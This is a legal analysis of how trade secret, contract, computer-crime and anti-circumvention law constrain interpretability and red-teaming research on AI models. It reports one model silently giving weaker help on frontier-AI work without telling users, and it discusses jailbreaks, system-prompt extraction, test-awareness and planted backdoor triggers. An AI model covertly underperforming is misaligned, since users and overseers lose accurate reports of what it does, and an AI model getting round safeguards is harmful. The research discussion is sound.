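Researchers also want to publish, and disclosing a trade secret can be unlawful even for a good reason. But Article 5 of the European Union directive requires courts to dismiss a trade secret claim if the defendant was exercising the right to freedom of expression and information, or was revealing misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. It also makes exceptions for workers who inform their representatives and for anyone protecting a legitimate interest that the law recognizes. Member states may protect trade secrets more strongly than the directive requires, but they can't remove these exceptions.

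The exception for wrongdoing covers some interpretability findings more clearly than others. If a researcher found activations showing that a company had trained a model to cheat on a legally required safety test, publishing that finding would reveal misconduct. Publishing evidence that the model had developed a dangerous behavior by accident might not, even if the public had more reason to worry about it. The researcher could then rely on freedom of expression, but the result would be harder to predict. The directive's explanation of that freedom specifically mentions investigative journalism but not academic research.

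American law has no equivalent exception for publication, but it does protect some whistleblowers. Under the US statute, as reproduced by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, an individual may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The individual may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. The immunity doesn't cover telling a newspaper or posting a paper online, and it doesn't excuse breaking into a computer to get the evidence. It also doesn't protect a researcher whose finding is alarming but suggests no violation of law.

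A court can stop academics from publishing before it decides who is right, as happened in England in 2013. Flavio Garcia, a computer scientist at the University of Birmingham, and several colleagues planned to publish a paper on Megamos Crypto, a chip in the security system of Volkswagen cars. They had found weaknesses in the system, and their paper disclosed the chip's secret algorithm. Volkswagen asked the High Court to prevent publication, and in June Justice Birss granted an interim injunction, which holds until trial, according to York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al*.

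The academics argued that they had reverse engineered the algorithm and that the public had an interest in knowing about the flaws. But they had worked from software of doubtful origin, which weakened their claim to have obtained the algorithm lawfully, even if they hadn't stolen anything themselves. After negotiations with Volkswagen, they published the paper in 2015 with one sentence removed. AI companies now replace their leading models every few months, so a two-year delay could leave an interpretability paper describing a model nobody uses.

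The case predates the directive, which gives defendants some protection against such orders. Before granting one, a judge must weigh the public interest and fundamental rights, and can demand evidence that a trade secret exists and that someone has acquired or used it unlawfully. Courts may also penalize a company that brings a plainly unfounded claim in bad faith, for instance to intimidate the defendant. But a court could still temporarily block a paper that contained real secrets.

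### Three researchers

A researcher with an ordinary account might time a chatbot's replies and infer that the company sends easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a larger model. Even if the company has never announced this and competitors might like to know it, it may not qualify as a trade secret, because anyone could find it out by timing the replies. If it does qualify, the researcher still learned it by testing a product on the market, which both American and European law allow in principle.

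The researcher would face more legal risk if they opened the account under a false identity or used someone else's login, because misrepresentation is an improper means of acquiring a trade secret. Using an AI agent to run the tests could also hurt the defense. Written Description describes an empirical study suggesting that judges and jurors are more likely to find misappropriation when the defendant used AI to obtain the secret. But if the researcher used an honest account and asked a modest number of questions, a trade secret claim against the published finding would probably fail.

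A second researcher downloads the weights of a closed model after an employee leaks them. This researcher didn't steal the file, but would almost certainly know, or have reason to know, where it came from. Studying it would then count as using a misappropriated secret. The strongest defense would be that the leak had spread so widely that the weights were no longer secret. The European Union directive requires courts to lift an interim order once the information stops being a trade secret, as long as the defendant didn't cause the change. An early downloader who passed the file on would have difficulty relying on this rule.

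The American statute adds harsher measures. In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can have property seized without warning its owner, and that might include a drive holding the weights. Stealing a trade secret, or knowingly possessing a stolen one, can bring up to ten years in prison. Under the text reproduced by WIPO, this applies only if the person intends to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intends or knows that this will injure the owner. A researcher who studied the weights on a private machine to write a safety paper would therefore have a good argument against a criminal charge. The same argument wouldn't defeat a civil suit, which doesn't require proof of such intent.

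A model's origin might matter even to researchers who use only open-weight models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, of distilling Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Tishler asks whether a startup that innocently built on a distilled open model could be liable once it had reason to know of the model's origin, and finds no obvious answer. The same question could arise for someone who studies Kimi's activations. The risk looks remote, because Anthropic would first have to show that Claude's outputs, or what Kimi learned from them, were trade secrets.

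A third researcher works inside a company under a confidentiality agreement and wants to publish how often the model's activations show awareness of being tested when its text does not. If that rate is a trade secret and the agreement forbids disclosing it, publication is misappropriation in both the United States and Europe. If it isn't a trade secret, the company can still sue for breach of contract, provided the agreement covers the finding. In Europe, the exception in Article 5 of the directive might defeat the trade secret claim, but the directive doesn't change contract law, so the researcher couldn't count on the exception to defeat the contract claim too.

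The wording of the agreement therefore matters more to this researcher than the statutory definition of a trade secret. A company can agree in advance to let researchers publish their findings but not the raw activations, or it can reserve the right to approve every sentence they publish. Researchers have the most influence over these terms before they accept access, because afterwards they have already agreed to them.

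People who leave a company's interpretability team keep more freedom than those agreements might suggest. The European Union directive doesn't let companies use trade secret law to restrict employees' use of skills and experience they honestly gained at work. In June 2026, a judge in California dismissed for the second time a suit in which xAI accused OpenAI of hiring xAI staff to obtain secrets. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her reasoning that asking new employees to talk about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft. A former employee can teach others how to build a better probe but can't take the activations it was trained on.

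### Few signs of suits, and no duty to share

No interpretability researcher is a defendant in these AI cases. OpenEvidence sued competitors, and xAI sued a company that had hired its staff. Apple also filed a trade secret suit against OpenAI in July 2026, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas* (2026). The academics in the Volkswagen case are the closest comparison, but they studied a car chip in a country whose courts were applying older law. This is too little evidence to estimate how likely a suit is. Few outsiders have had the internals of a closed model to disclose, and if a researcher drops a paper after a lawyer's letter, there is no court judgment to count.

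For most researchers, trade secret law matters mainly because of what it lets companies do before any dispute begins. A company can keep its weights private and require outsiders to promise secrecy before seeing them. It has a reason to do so, because the law requires reasonable protection of a trade secret, and sharing model internals without conditions could weaken a later claim.

Neither the American statute nor the European Union directive gives researchers a right to see a model's weights or activations. Any obligation to disclose them would have to come from another law. The directive permits such laws, because it does not affect rules that require companies to disclose trade secrets to the public or the authorities for reasons of public interest.

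## What do the terms of service forbid?

A company's terms of service can forbid research that trade secret law allows, including tests of a product on the market.

OpenAI and Anthropic each have one contract for individuals and another for API customers. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since January 1, 2026, cover ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in force since October 8, 2025, cover the Claude app, and its *Commercial Terms of Service* cover its API. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to both kinds of customer. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such documents, dates the commercial terms to June 17, 2025, and the current usage policy to November 12, 2026.

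### Four restrictions compared

The table compares the two companies' rules for individuals with Google's general terms of May 2024 and the terms that Midjourney, an image generator, used in the winter of 2023–24.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | No attempt to discover "underlying components", including models | No reverse engineering or reducing the service "to human-readable form" | No reverse engineering to extract trade secrets or other proprietary information | No reverse engineering of the service or its images |
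| Bypassing safeguards | No bypassing "protective measures or safety mitigations" | No jailbreaking "without prior authorization" | No jailbreaking outside Google's own testing programs | No bypassing of safety guardrails |
| Automated querying | No extracting output "programmatically" | No bots or scripts, except through the API | No automated access that ignores a web page's machine-readable instructions | No automated tools |
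| Using outputs to build models | No models that "compete with OpenAI" | No training of an AI model without prior authorization | No developing of machine learning models | No competitive research |

Jailbreaking means writing a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Anthropic's phrase about human-readable form comes from older software contracts, where it means turning a program back into source code. It also happens to describe interpretability research, although customers can't do that research on Claude.

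OpenAI and Anthropic ban reverse engineering except where the law prohibits such a ban. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same exception. Under the EU's Software Directive, a contract can't stop a lawful user of a program from observing how it works in order to understand the ideas behind it. But the directive was written for people who have a copy of the program, so it may not help someone who only sends prompts to a server.

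None of the OpenAI or Anthropic documents above makes a general exception for research. Anthropic protects security research on computer systems whose owners have agreed to it, and lets approved applicants in cybersecurity and the life sciences use Claude with adjusted safeguards. Neither provision mentions the study of Claude itself. Some companies have made exceptions elsewhere. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that companies promise not to sue or suspend good-faith researchers. In a summary of that paper, Longpre and colleagues reported that Cohere, a Canadian developer, allowed "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks" by people who responsibly disclosed what they found. OpenAI had extended a promise of legal protection to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of their proposal.

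The limits on automated querying matter less because researchers can buy API access, which is meant for automated use. The other three restrictions also apply to API access. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to "reverse engineer or duplicate the Services". The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement with businesses and developers defined reverse engineering to include "model extraction or stealing attacks". OpenAI replaced that version on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas.

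### How the restrictions apply to research

A researcher who wants to estimate a model's size can collect logits for many prompts, if the API returns enough of them, and calculate how many independent directions they vary in. That number usually equals the number of activations the model's last layer produces for each token. The experiment appears to breach OpenAI's terms, because the researcher is trying to discover a fact about an underlying component and the clause covers attempts. Anthropic's commercial terms also cover attempts, but a court would have to decide whether measuring one dimension amounts to reverse engineering "the Services". Google's wording would be more permissive if the dimension were already public. It is also unclear where the prohibited activity begins, since someone who guesses a model's size from its price and speed is trying to discover the same thing.

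A second researcher trains a small model to imitate a closed one, then studies the small model's activations. OpenAI's consumer terms forbid this only if the small model competes with OpenAI. A model that stays on a university computer probably doesn't, but the terms don't define competition. OpenAI's 2025 business agreement allowed customers to train classifiers, which sort data into categories, as long as they did not distribute them. That exception would not have covered an imitation that writes text. Its ban on distribution also conflicts with the scientific practice of releasing models so that others can check the results.

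Anthropic's rules on imitation are stricter and less consistent. Its usage policy requires permission to train any AI model on Claude's outputs, but its help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows customers to train models that don't compete with its own, such as tools for sentiment analysis. The same page prohibits "using Outputs as training targets for models", which is how imitation works. A careful researcher would ask for written permission, and Anthropic could refuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* argues that imitation helps foreign developers get around American export controls, a concern that has little to do with academics.

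A third researcher publishes an account of how a safeguard failed. None of the restrictions in the table mentions publication. If the researcher jailbroke the model to find the fault, the jailbreak was the breach, and the paper is only evidence of it. A user who found the same fault by accident would have broken none of the four rules.

Another clause in Anthropic's consumer terms might apply even to that user. It forbids using the service for conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". Read literally, the clause could cover collecting material for a critical paper. A court would have good reason to read it more narrowly, because the US Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids standard contract terms that stop individuals from publishing reviews or assessments of a product. The Act protects the publication but not a jailbreak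 that came before it. Anthropic's commercial terms contain no such clause, which is another reason to do this research through the API.

### Suspension and hidden limits

The quickest sanction is closing the account. OpenAI may suspend a user if it determines that the user broke the terms or that the use could cause "risk or harm to OpenAI, our users, or anyone else". Anthropic may warn a customer it merely suspects of violating the usage policy, or slow, limit, suspend or terminate the customer's access. Neither company needs a court's approval. Under its commercial terms, Anthropic can also end the contract without giving a reason, with 30 days' notice.

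Longpre and colleagues examined seven developers in early 2024 and found that none fully committed to explaining suspensions or hearing appeals. OpenAI's current terms let suspended users appeal to the company through its support team, and Anthropic's refer them to instructions for appealing to Anthropic.

A company can also make its model less useful without closing a user's account. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its system card disclosed that the model would limit its help with developing frontier language models. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable would still reply to such requests, but less effectively and without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic and defended it as a way of enforcing its terms.

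After protests, Anthropic announced that it would make the limits visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's apology, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Willison, a software developer, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction. Hidden limits can do more damage to research than a suspension, because a suspended researcher knows that the experiment has stopped. Someone who measured Fable's ability to write training code might have published a score that was too low without finding out why.

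### Damages for breach of contract

To win damages, a company would have to show that the researcher agreed to the terms, broke them and caused a loss by doing so. American courts usually accept that a person agreed to terms by clicking a button next to a clear notice. Loss is harder to prove. A researcher who asks a model a few thousand questions pays for them, and if the company loses customers after a paper describes a fault in the model, they may have left because of the fault rather than because the researcher broke the terms to find it.

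The contracts also affect how much a researcher could owe. Anthropic's commercial terms exclude lost profits for both sides and limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A researcher who spent $600 on the API in that time would owe at most $600, apart from a duty to cover claims that other people bring against Anthropic. The consumer terms cap only Anthropic's liability, and they require users who breach them to cover the company's resulting losses and reasonable legal fees. A court might limit that duty to claims by third parties, but the wording would still worry researchers without a university's lawyers. OpenAI's 2025 business agreement had a similar cap on each side's liability but lifted it for willful misconduct, and OpenAI could have argued that deliberate jailbreaking qualified.

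Few such disputes would produce a public ruling. OpenAI's terms require private arbitration for most of them, unless the user opts out within 30 days of creating an account. The company can still ask a court to stop unauthorized use.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act after *Van Buren*

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is more frightening because violating it can lead to criminal charges as well as lawsuits. It forbids accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. If breaking terms of service counted as exceeding authorized access, anyone who jailbroke a chatbot might be committing a federal crime.

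The Supreme Court made that reading much less plausible in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database. His login gave him access to the database, but department rules forbade using it this way. The Court held, six to three, that the Act covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not people who use permitted access for an improper purpose. A researcher who asks a model forbidden questions through a valid account is in much the same position as Van Buren. The Court left open whether a contract alone, without a technical barrier, can put part of a computer off limits. A company that bases a civil suit on financial loss must also show that it lost at least $5,000 within a year.

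In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied the Act to AI agents. Amazon had won an injunction against Perplexity, whose Comet browser can act on websites for its users. The court set the injunction aside because Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's servers. It reasoned that when a user directs an agent, the user is the one who accesses the site. A researcher who tells an agent to run ten thousand tests therefore can't shift responsibility to the agent's developer. The ruling doesn't undo *Van Buren*, and according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, it covers only the Act and its Californian equivalent and leaves Amazon's contract claims open.

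The risk grows after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that Power Ventures broke the Act by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook revoked its permission by letter and blocked its IP addresses. A suspended researcher who opens a second account would breach Anthropic's rule against getting around a ban and might face the same claim under the Act. In 2022 the Justice Department directed prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but companies can still sue, and research on sycophancy or test awareness may not count as security research.

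### Are the terms enforceable?

Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argued in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that many of these terms would fail in court. A software license usually works because copyright bars people from copying the program without permission, so the owner can attach conditions to that permission. Henderson and Lemley doubt that AI companies hold a copyright in their models' outputs or weights, because American copyright law requires a human author. A chatbot's reply generally lacks one, and the weights are numbers that an automated process produced.

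Without copyright, a company has to rely mainly on contract, which binds only people who agreed to it. Someone who trains a model on ChatGPT replies that other users posted online may never have agreed to OpenAI's terms. A contract claim against a customer may also fail if it would give the company something like a copyright under state law, because federal copyright law can override it. In 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco used this reasoning against the social network X, which had sued Bright Data for scraping and selling public posts.

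Copyright law is more likely to override a ban on training with outputs than a ban on jailbreaking, because the former restricts copying, whereas the latter restricts how customers behave on the company's own servers. The training ban also suppresses competition, and Henderson and Lemley expect rules against competition to be less enforceable than rules on responsible use. A researcher who imitates a model would therefore probably have a better defense than one who tests its safeguards, even though testing safeguards may benefit the public more.

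When they wrote, no developer had sought damages or an injunction to enforce such terms. That supports their doubts, but companies may also have had no need to sue.

### Deterrence and the record of suspensions

An unenforceable term can still discourage research, because the company can close an account without proving anything. Longpre and colleagues point out that researchers often depend on the same account for other work, so a single risky experiment could end several projects. They describe researchers choosing milder topics, waiting for someone else to go first, or sharing findings only with close contacts. In 2024 the US Copyright Office similarly attributed AI researchers' difficulties mainly to companies' contracts and control over their platforms. *The Mirage* also gives the chilling of good-faith research as a reason not to enforce these terms, so Henderson, who worked on both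 papers, evidently sees no conflict between their arguments.

Companies have also described testing as wrongdoing when it suited them. Longpre and colleagues note that OpenAI sought to dismiss a *New York Times* lawsuit partly by alleging that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

The best-documented suspensions are those of the film concept artist Reid Southen, who found in late 2023 that Midjourney would produce near copies of frames from well-known films. Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2024 that Midjourney banned Southen without refunding the subscription after the first results appeared online, and banned Southen again after more results from a new account were published. The timing suggests that Midjourney was reacting to the publicity, but many companies would have had a separate reason to act against the second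 account, because Southen opened it after a ban.

There is little evidence of other cases. Longpre and colleagues write that companies have suspended researchers' accounts without warning or appeal, but they cite only the article by Marcus and Southen, and Southen is one of their coauthors. Their evidence that researchers are deterred more widely comes from informal discussions among themselves and colleagues. In September 2024 *Ars Technica* reported that OpenAI had emailed warnings to users who tried to make its o1 model reveal its hidden reasoning, and that one recipient worked on testing AI systems for security flaws. These were threats, not suspensions. None of the cases involved activations or weights. Researchers may keep quiet about a ban while they appeal it, or avoid the experiments that would lead to one, so the small number of known cases doesn't prove that the risk is small.

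### Licenses for open-weight models

Open-weight licenses contain fewer of these limits. Meta's Llama 3.1 license lets people modify the model and use its outputs to train other models, though anyone who distributes the resulting model must begin its name with "Llama". Earlier versions, including the Llama 2 license, forbade using outputs to improve any other large language model. Meta also has an acceptable use policy and requires companies whose products have more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate license. None of these terms stops a researcher from reading activations, fitting probes or fine-tuning away a safeguard to test how robust it is.

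Other developers impose even fewer restrictions. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT license, a short, permissive software license, and expressly allowed distillation. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 license, so researchers may do things to those models that OpenAI's terms forbid them to do to ChatGPT.

If a researcher breaches the Llama license, Meta can terminate it and require them to delete the weights. But the researcher's copy would keep working until Meta won in court, where it would have to address a question Henderson and Lemley raise, whether anyone owns a copyright in weights.

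## Do anti-circumvention laws apply to AI models?

American anti-circumvention law protects only copyrighted works, so whether anyone owns a copyright in weights matters here as well as for licenses. Congress passed that law, Section 1201, in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, mainly to stop people from breaking the digital locks on films, music and software. It is probably no obstacle to questioning a chatbot on a company's server, but it could be a serious one for a researcher who wants to unlock a model stored on a phone or laptop.

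### How Section 1201 works

Suppose a laptop comes with a writing assistant whose model is stored on the disk in an encrypted file. A researcher who owns the laptop wants to record the model's activations, so she decrypts the file without the developer's permission.

To win a claim under Section 1201, the developer would have to show that the file contains a copyrighted work, that the encryption "effectively controls access" to that work, and that the defendant circumvented the encryption. Under the statute, encryption effectively controls access if, in ordinary operation, a person must apply some information, process or treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. A password or decryption key qualifies, even if the lock is weak. Circumvention includes decrypting the work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the lock, without the owner's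 authority.

The researcher could be liable for getting past the lock even if everything they did afterwards was lawful. American copyright law allows some copying for research and criticism as fair use, but fair use is a defense to copyright infringement, and circumvention is a separate violation. Appeals courts disagree about whether circumvention must be connected to infringement. The Federal Circuit required a reasonable connection between the two in a 2004 case about garage-door openers. The Ninth Circuit rejected that requirement in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about software that played *World of Warcraft* automatically.

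A copyright owner can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proving any loss. Criminal penalties apply only to people who act willfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain, so most academics have little reason to fear them.

### Permanent exceptions and temporary exemptions

Section 1201 has several permanent exceptions, and three of them sound useful to researchers. The reverse engineering exception lets a lawful user of a program bypass a lock to learn what an independently written program needs to work with it. A researcher could argue that software for reading a model's activations has to work with the model. But the exception covers only the information needed to make the two work together, and the researcher would go on to study the model itself.

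The exception for encryption research protects people who study flaws in encryption, so it doesn't help someone who breaks a model file's encryption only to get the weights. The exception for security testing fits research on model weights better. It lets people test a computer for security flaws with the permission of its owner or operator, and researchers can give themselves permission to test their own laptops. They must still be looking for a security flaw, and they must not break any other law.

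Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions. Supporters of an exemption must show that the ban interferes with lawful uses of a particular class of works, or probably will within three years. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office, gathers evidence, consults the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), and makes a recommendation to the Librarian. The first cycle produced two exemptions in 2000, and in 2024 the Register recommended more than two dozen.

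These exemptions cover only the act of circumvention. Section 1201 also bans supplying tools for it, and the Librarian has no authority to lift that ban, according to the Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021). NTIA's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024), a letter to the Copyright Office, warned that most people can use an exemption only with someone else's help. This limit would affect interpretability researchers, since they depend on software that other groups write and share.

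### The 2024 petition

In the summer of 2023, Jonathan Weiss asked for an exemption that would let people bypass access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases". The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes the arguments that followed. Weiss proposed no legal wording and did not take part in the hearings, so other supporters soon shaped the proposal.

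The Hacking Policy Council, which promotes legal protection for security research, and two companies, HackerOne and OpenPolicy, wanted the exemption to also cover research on other harmful outputs, such as sexual imagery and copyright infringement. The council and OpenPolicy also asked for it to extend beyond generative AI to any computer program on a device "on which an AI system operates". The supporters first called the work "alignment" research and later "trustworthiness" research. Academics from MIT, Princeton and Stanford, including Longpre, joined them as part of a wider campaign to protect researchers.

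The opponents were an association of app developers, the organizations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of trade groups for film, music, games and news. They objected that the proposal was too broad. Manufacturers were building AI into televisions and disc players, so an exemption for any program on such a device might let people unlock films. They also argued that the supporters had not identified any lock that researchers needed to get past, and that the real obstacle was the companies' terms of service, which the Copyright Office cannot change.

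Other parts of the government sided with the supporters. The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote that good-faith research into bias and other harmful outputs could be as critical as security research has been for computers. It asked the Office to clarify how far the existing exemption for security research covered AI, and to consider how to cover research on bias. Senator Mark Warner also wrote in support of such research. NTIA recommended a new exemption but proposed dropping the supporters' condition that researchers use a lawfully acquired device or have permission from the system's owner or operator. That condition would have excluded most of the work the researchers had described, because they were testing companies' servers without permission.

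Shira Perlmutter, then the Register of Copyrights, recommended denying the exemption on October 18, 2024. The Librarian of Congress's final rule, published in the Federal Register, took effect ten days later without it.

### Why the Register recommended denial

Perlmutter agreed that the research was valuable. She narrowed the proposal to programs in generative AI systems that companies run on their own servers, because the supporters' evidence was mostly about these. Copyright probably protected some of these programs, such as the user interface and the filters, and she thought the research would probably be fair use.

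The petition failed because the supporters could not show that Section 1201 was causing their problems. They had to prove that, without it, they could lawfully get the access they needed. But the companies controlled the servers and, even without Section 1201, could still close accounts, limit use or change a model during an experiment. Perlmutter supported this point by quoting a paper the supporters had cited, in which Longpre and colleagues pointed out that legal protection would not stop companies from suspending accounts.

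One of the academics' complaints was that companies had blocked access to model internals, namely logits that used to be available. An exemption would not have restored access, because the companies had stopped sending the logits and researchers had no locked copy to open.

Perlmutter also doubted that the conduct the supporters described was circumvention. She considered each of the three kinds of technical measure they had named.

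| Measure | How researchers described getting past it | Perlmutter's view | NTIA's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account requirements | Breaking the terms of an account, or opening a new one after a ban | Logging in with valid credentials is not circumvention | Agreed |
| Rate limits, which cap how fast a user can send prompts | Waiting between prompts, switching network addresses or opening another account | The limits do not control access to a work, and waiting is closer to obeying them | Agreed |
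| Safeguards against harmful output | Jailbreak prompts, or fine-tuning | The safeguards do not control access to a work, and the system processes these prompts like any others | Some jailbreaks probably are circumvention |

A password system is a standard example of an access control, so a researcher who hacked past one could violate Section 1201. None of the supporters proposed to do that. Most federal trial courts that have considered the point agree with Perlmutter that someone who enters a valid password has not circumvented anything, even if they had no right to use it. NTIA added that if opening a second account counted as circumvention, ordinary disputes between websites and their users could become federal cases, possibly criminal ones.

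NTIA and Perlmutter disagreed about system prompts. NTIA thought that if a developer trained its model not to reveal these instructions, which might be copyrighted, a jailbreak to obtain them would be circumvention. Perlmutter replied that, on the evidence before her, jailbreak prompts were unlikely to qualify as circumvention. She had the better argument for most safeguards, because they limit what a model writes and don't guard an existing work. NTIA's example is harder to dismiss, because a system prompt exists before anyone asks for it.

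The supporters also claimed that fear of Section 1201 discouraged research. As evidence, they cited a study of jailbreaks that left Baidu's chatbot out of its main experiments because the Chinese company suspended accounts after repeated attempts. Perlmutter accepted that the suspensions had limited the study, but the researchers had not said they would have bypassed Baidu's controls if the law had allowed it. She also pointed to several studies of closed chatbots that had gone ahead without apparent trouble.

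NTIA gave more weight to the academics' stated fears. It reasoned that a researcher willing to risk a breach of contract might still fear the heavier penalties under Section 1201. That is plausible, but nobody named a project that Section 1201 had stopped.

### A partial win

The denial was also a partial win for the supporters. The Hacking Policy Council and the academics had asked the Office to say plainly if it thought these measures fell outside Section 1201, and Perlmutter largely did so. Her answer was in one respect better than an exemption, because if the law doesn't apply to researchers, they don't have to meet an exemption's conditions or depend on the Librarian to renew it every three years. Perlmutter also warned that an unnecessary exemption could do harm by implying that anyone outside its terms was breaking the law.

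A court may find Register Perlmutter's reasoning persuasive but doesn't have to follow it, and she described parts of the evidence as thin. A company whose system prompt leaked could cite NTIA's view in a lawsuit. Perlmutter's finding also did not change the companies' contracts.

### Models on phones and laptops

Perlmutter's reasoning does not apply well to the encrypted writing assistant. She left devices out of her analysis because the supporters had given no examples of research on them. A developer that puts a copy of its model on millions of laptops can't keep the weights secret by withholding them, so it has to rely on a technical barrier such as encryption. A decryption key is the kind of information the statute describes, and decrypting a work is one of the first examples in its definition of circumvention.

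The researcher also has more to gain, since anyone who opens the laptop's file has the weights and can obtain any activation or gradient. An exemption could therefore let the researcher study a copy of such a model that they own but are not allowed to open. It would not require the developer to supply the key or to keep putting models on laptops. It also would not give access to the largest models, which need far more memory than a laptop has.

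Whether a lock controls access can depend on how the developer built the product. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), the printer maker Lexmark claimed that a security check between its printers and toner cartridges controlled access to the printer's software. The Sixth Circuit disagreed, because anyone who bought the printer could read the software from its memory. By the same reasoning, if an app requires a login but leaves its model unencrypted on the disk, the login probably doesn't control access to the weights.

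An open-weight model such as Llama usually has no lock to bypass once the researcher has the file. Some researchers fine-tune these models to undo the training that makes them refuse harmful requests. Perlmutter thought such training was unlikely to count as an access control, partly because customers can accidentally weaken it when fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose. She was discussing fine-tuning on companies' servers, but the argument is at least as strong for a model on the researcher's own computer.

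### Does copyright protect weights?

The case against the laptop's owner still depends on whether the lock protects a copyrighted work. In 2024 Perlmutter wrote that the copyright status of generative AI models had not been "conclusively determined".

American law defines a computer program as a set of statements or instructions that a computer uses, directly or indirectly, to bring about a certain result. A developer could argue that weights are indirect instructions, since they determine what the model computes. A skeptic would answer that weights are data, which a separate program reads and multiplies.

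Authorship is a bigger difficulty. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about a picture made by an AI system, a federal appeals court held that a copyrighted work needs a human author. That supports Henderson and Lemley's doubts about a copyright in weights. A developer might argue that its engineers choose the architecture, data and training method much as a photographer chooses the scene and settings before a machine makes the picture. But no engineer can predict the value of any one of eight billion weights, while a photographer has a fair idea of how the picture will look. The argument against copyright seems stronger, though a court could decide that the engineers' choices amount to authorship.

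The developer may not need to win this argument. An app usually contains ordinary code as well as weights, and copyright protects that code if people wrote it. If one lock covers the whole package, a researcher who bypasses it gets access to the code too, even if they want only the weights. A developer that encrypted the weights in a separate file would have a weaker claim.

### Does the security-research exemption cover interpretability?

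The Librarian of Congress has granted a temporary exemption for good-faith security research on computer programs. It covers research on a device the researcher lawfully acquired, or on a computer whose owner or operator has given permission. The researcher must be testing for, investigating or correcting "a security flaw or vulnerability", must take care to avoid harming anyone, and must use the results mainly to "promote the security or safety" of such devices or their users.

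Searching the writing assistant's activations for a hidden trigger is a search for a security flaw in the ordinary sense, if the trigger was planted during training and makes the model send private files to a stranger. Tracing how the same model adds two numbers is not, and studying whether it flatters its user or recognizes when someone is testing it falls in between. NTIA wanted the Office to read the existing exemption broadly if it declined to recommend a new one. NTIA reasoned that a biased or harmful output could itself be a flaw, and that correcting it would make the system safer. The Justice Department thought the existing exemption already covered many studies of the security and integrity of AI models, but perhaps not research on bias.

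Register Perlmutter declined to adopt NTIA's broad reading. Nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption, and she wasn't sure that the evidence would have supported an expansion. A researcher who relied on NTIA's reading would therefore be making an argument that she had considered and left open.

The exemption also covers only computer programs. If weights are neither a program nor any other kind of copyrighted work, Section 1201 does not cover a lock that protects only the weights, and the researcher needs no exemption. If a court treated weights as another kind of copyrighted work, such as an original compilation of data, Section 1201 would cover the lock and the exemption might not help.

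### The 2027 cycle

Perlmutter invited the supporters to return with better evidence, and the next cycle has begun. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), petitions were due on August 24, 2026. On October 28, the Office issued a notice that grouped the proposals into ten classes. Supporters' first comments are due on December 7, opponents' comments on February 22, 2027, and replies on March 22.

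The Office identifies only Class 8, which concerns software repair, in its summary of the cycle and does not say whether any other class covers AI research. If none does, supporters of a new exemption will have to wait for the following cycle, which should end in 2030. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which will get a full review. The exemption for security research should therefore continue until October 2030.

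If one of the classes covers AI research, its supporters will face the same burden of proof as in 2024. A strong submission would name three things that the 2024 petition did not: a model on a device that people can buy, the lock that protects it, and a study that researchers gave up because of Section 1201.

### European rules

EU law treats computer programs differently from other works. The Copyright Directive of 2001 requires member states to ban the circumvention of locks on works such as films, music and text. For computer programs, the Software Directive instead applies to people who distribute tools intended solely for circumvention, or possess them for commercial purposes. A person who unlocks a program on their own laptop may therefore break no anti-circumvention rule, but could still infringe copyright by copying the program without permission.

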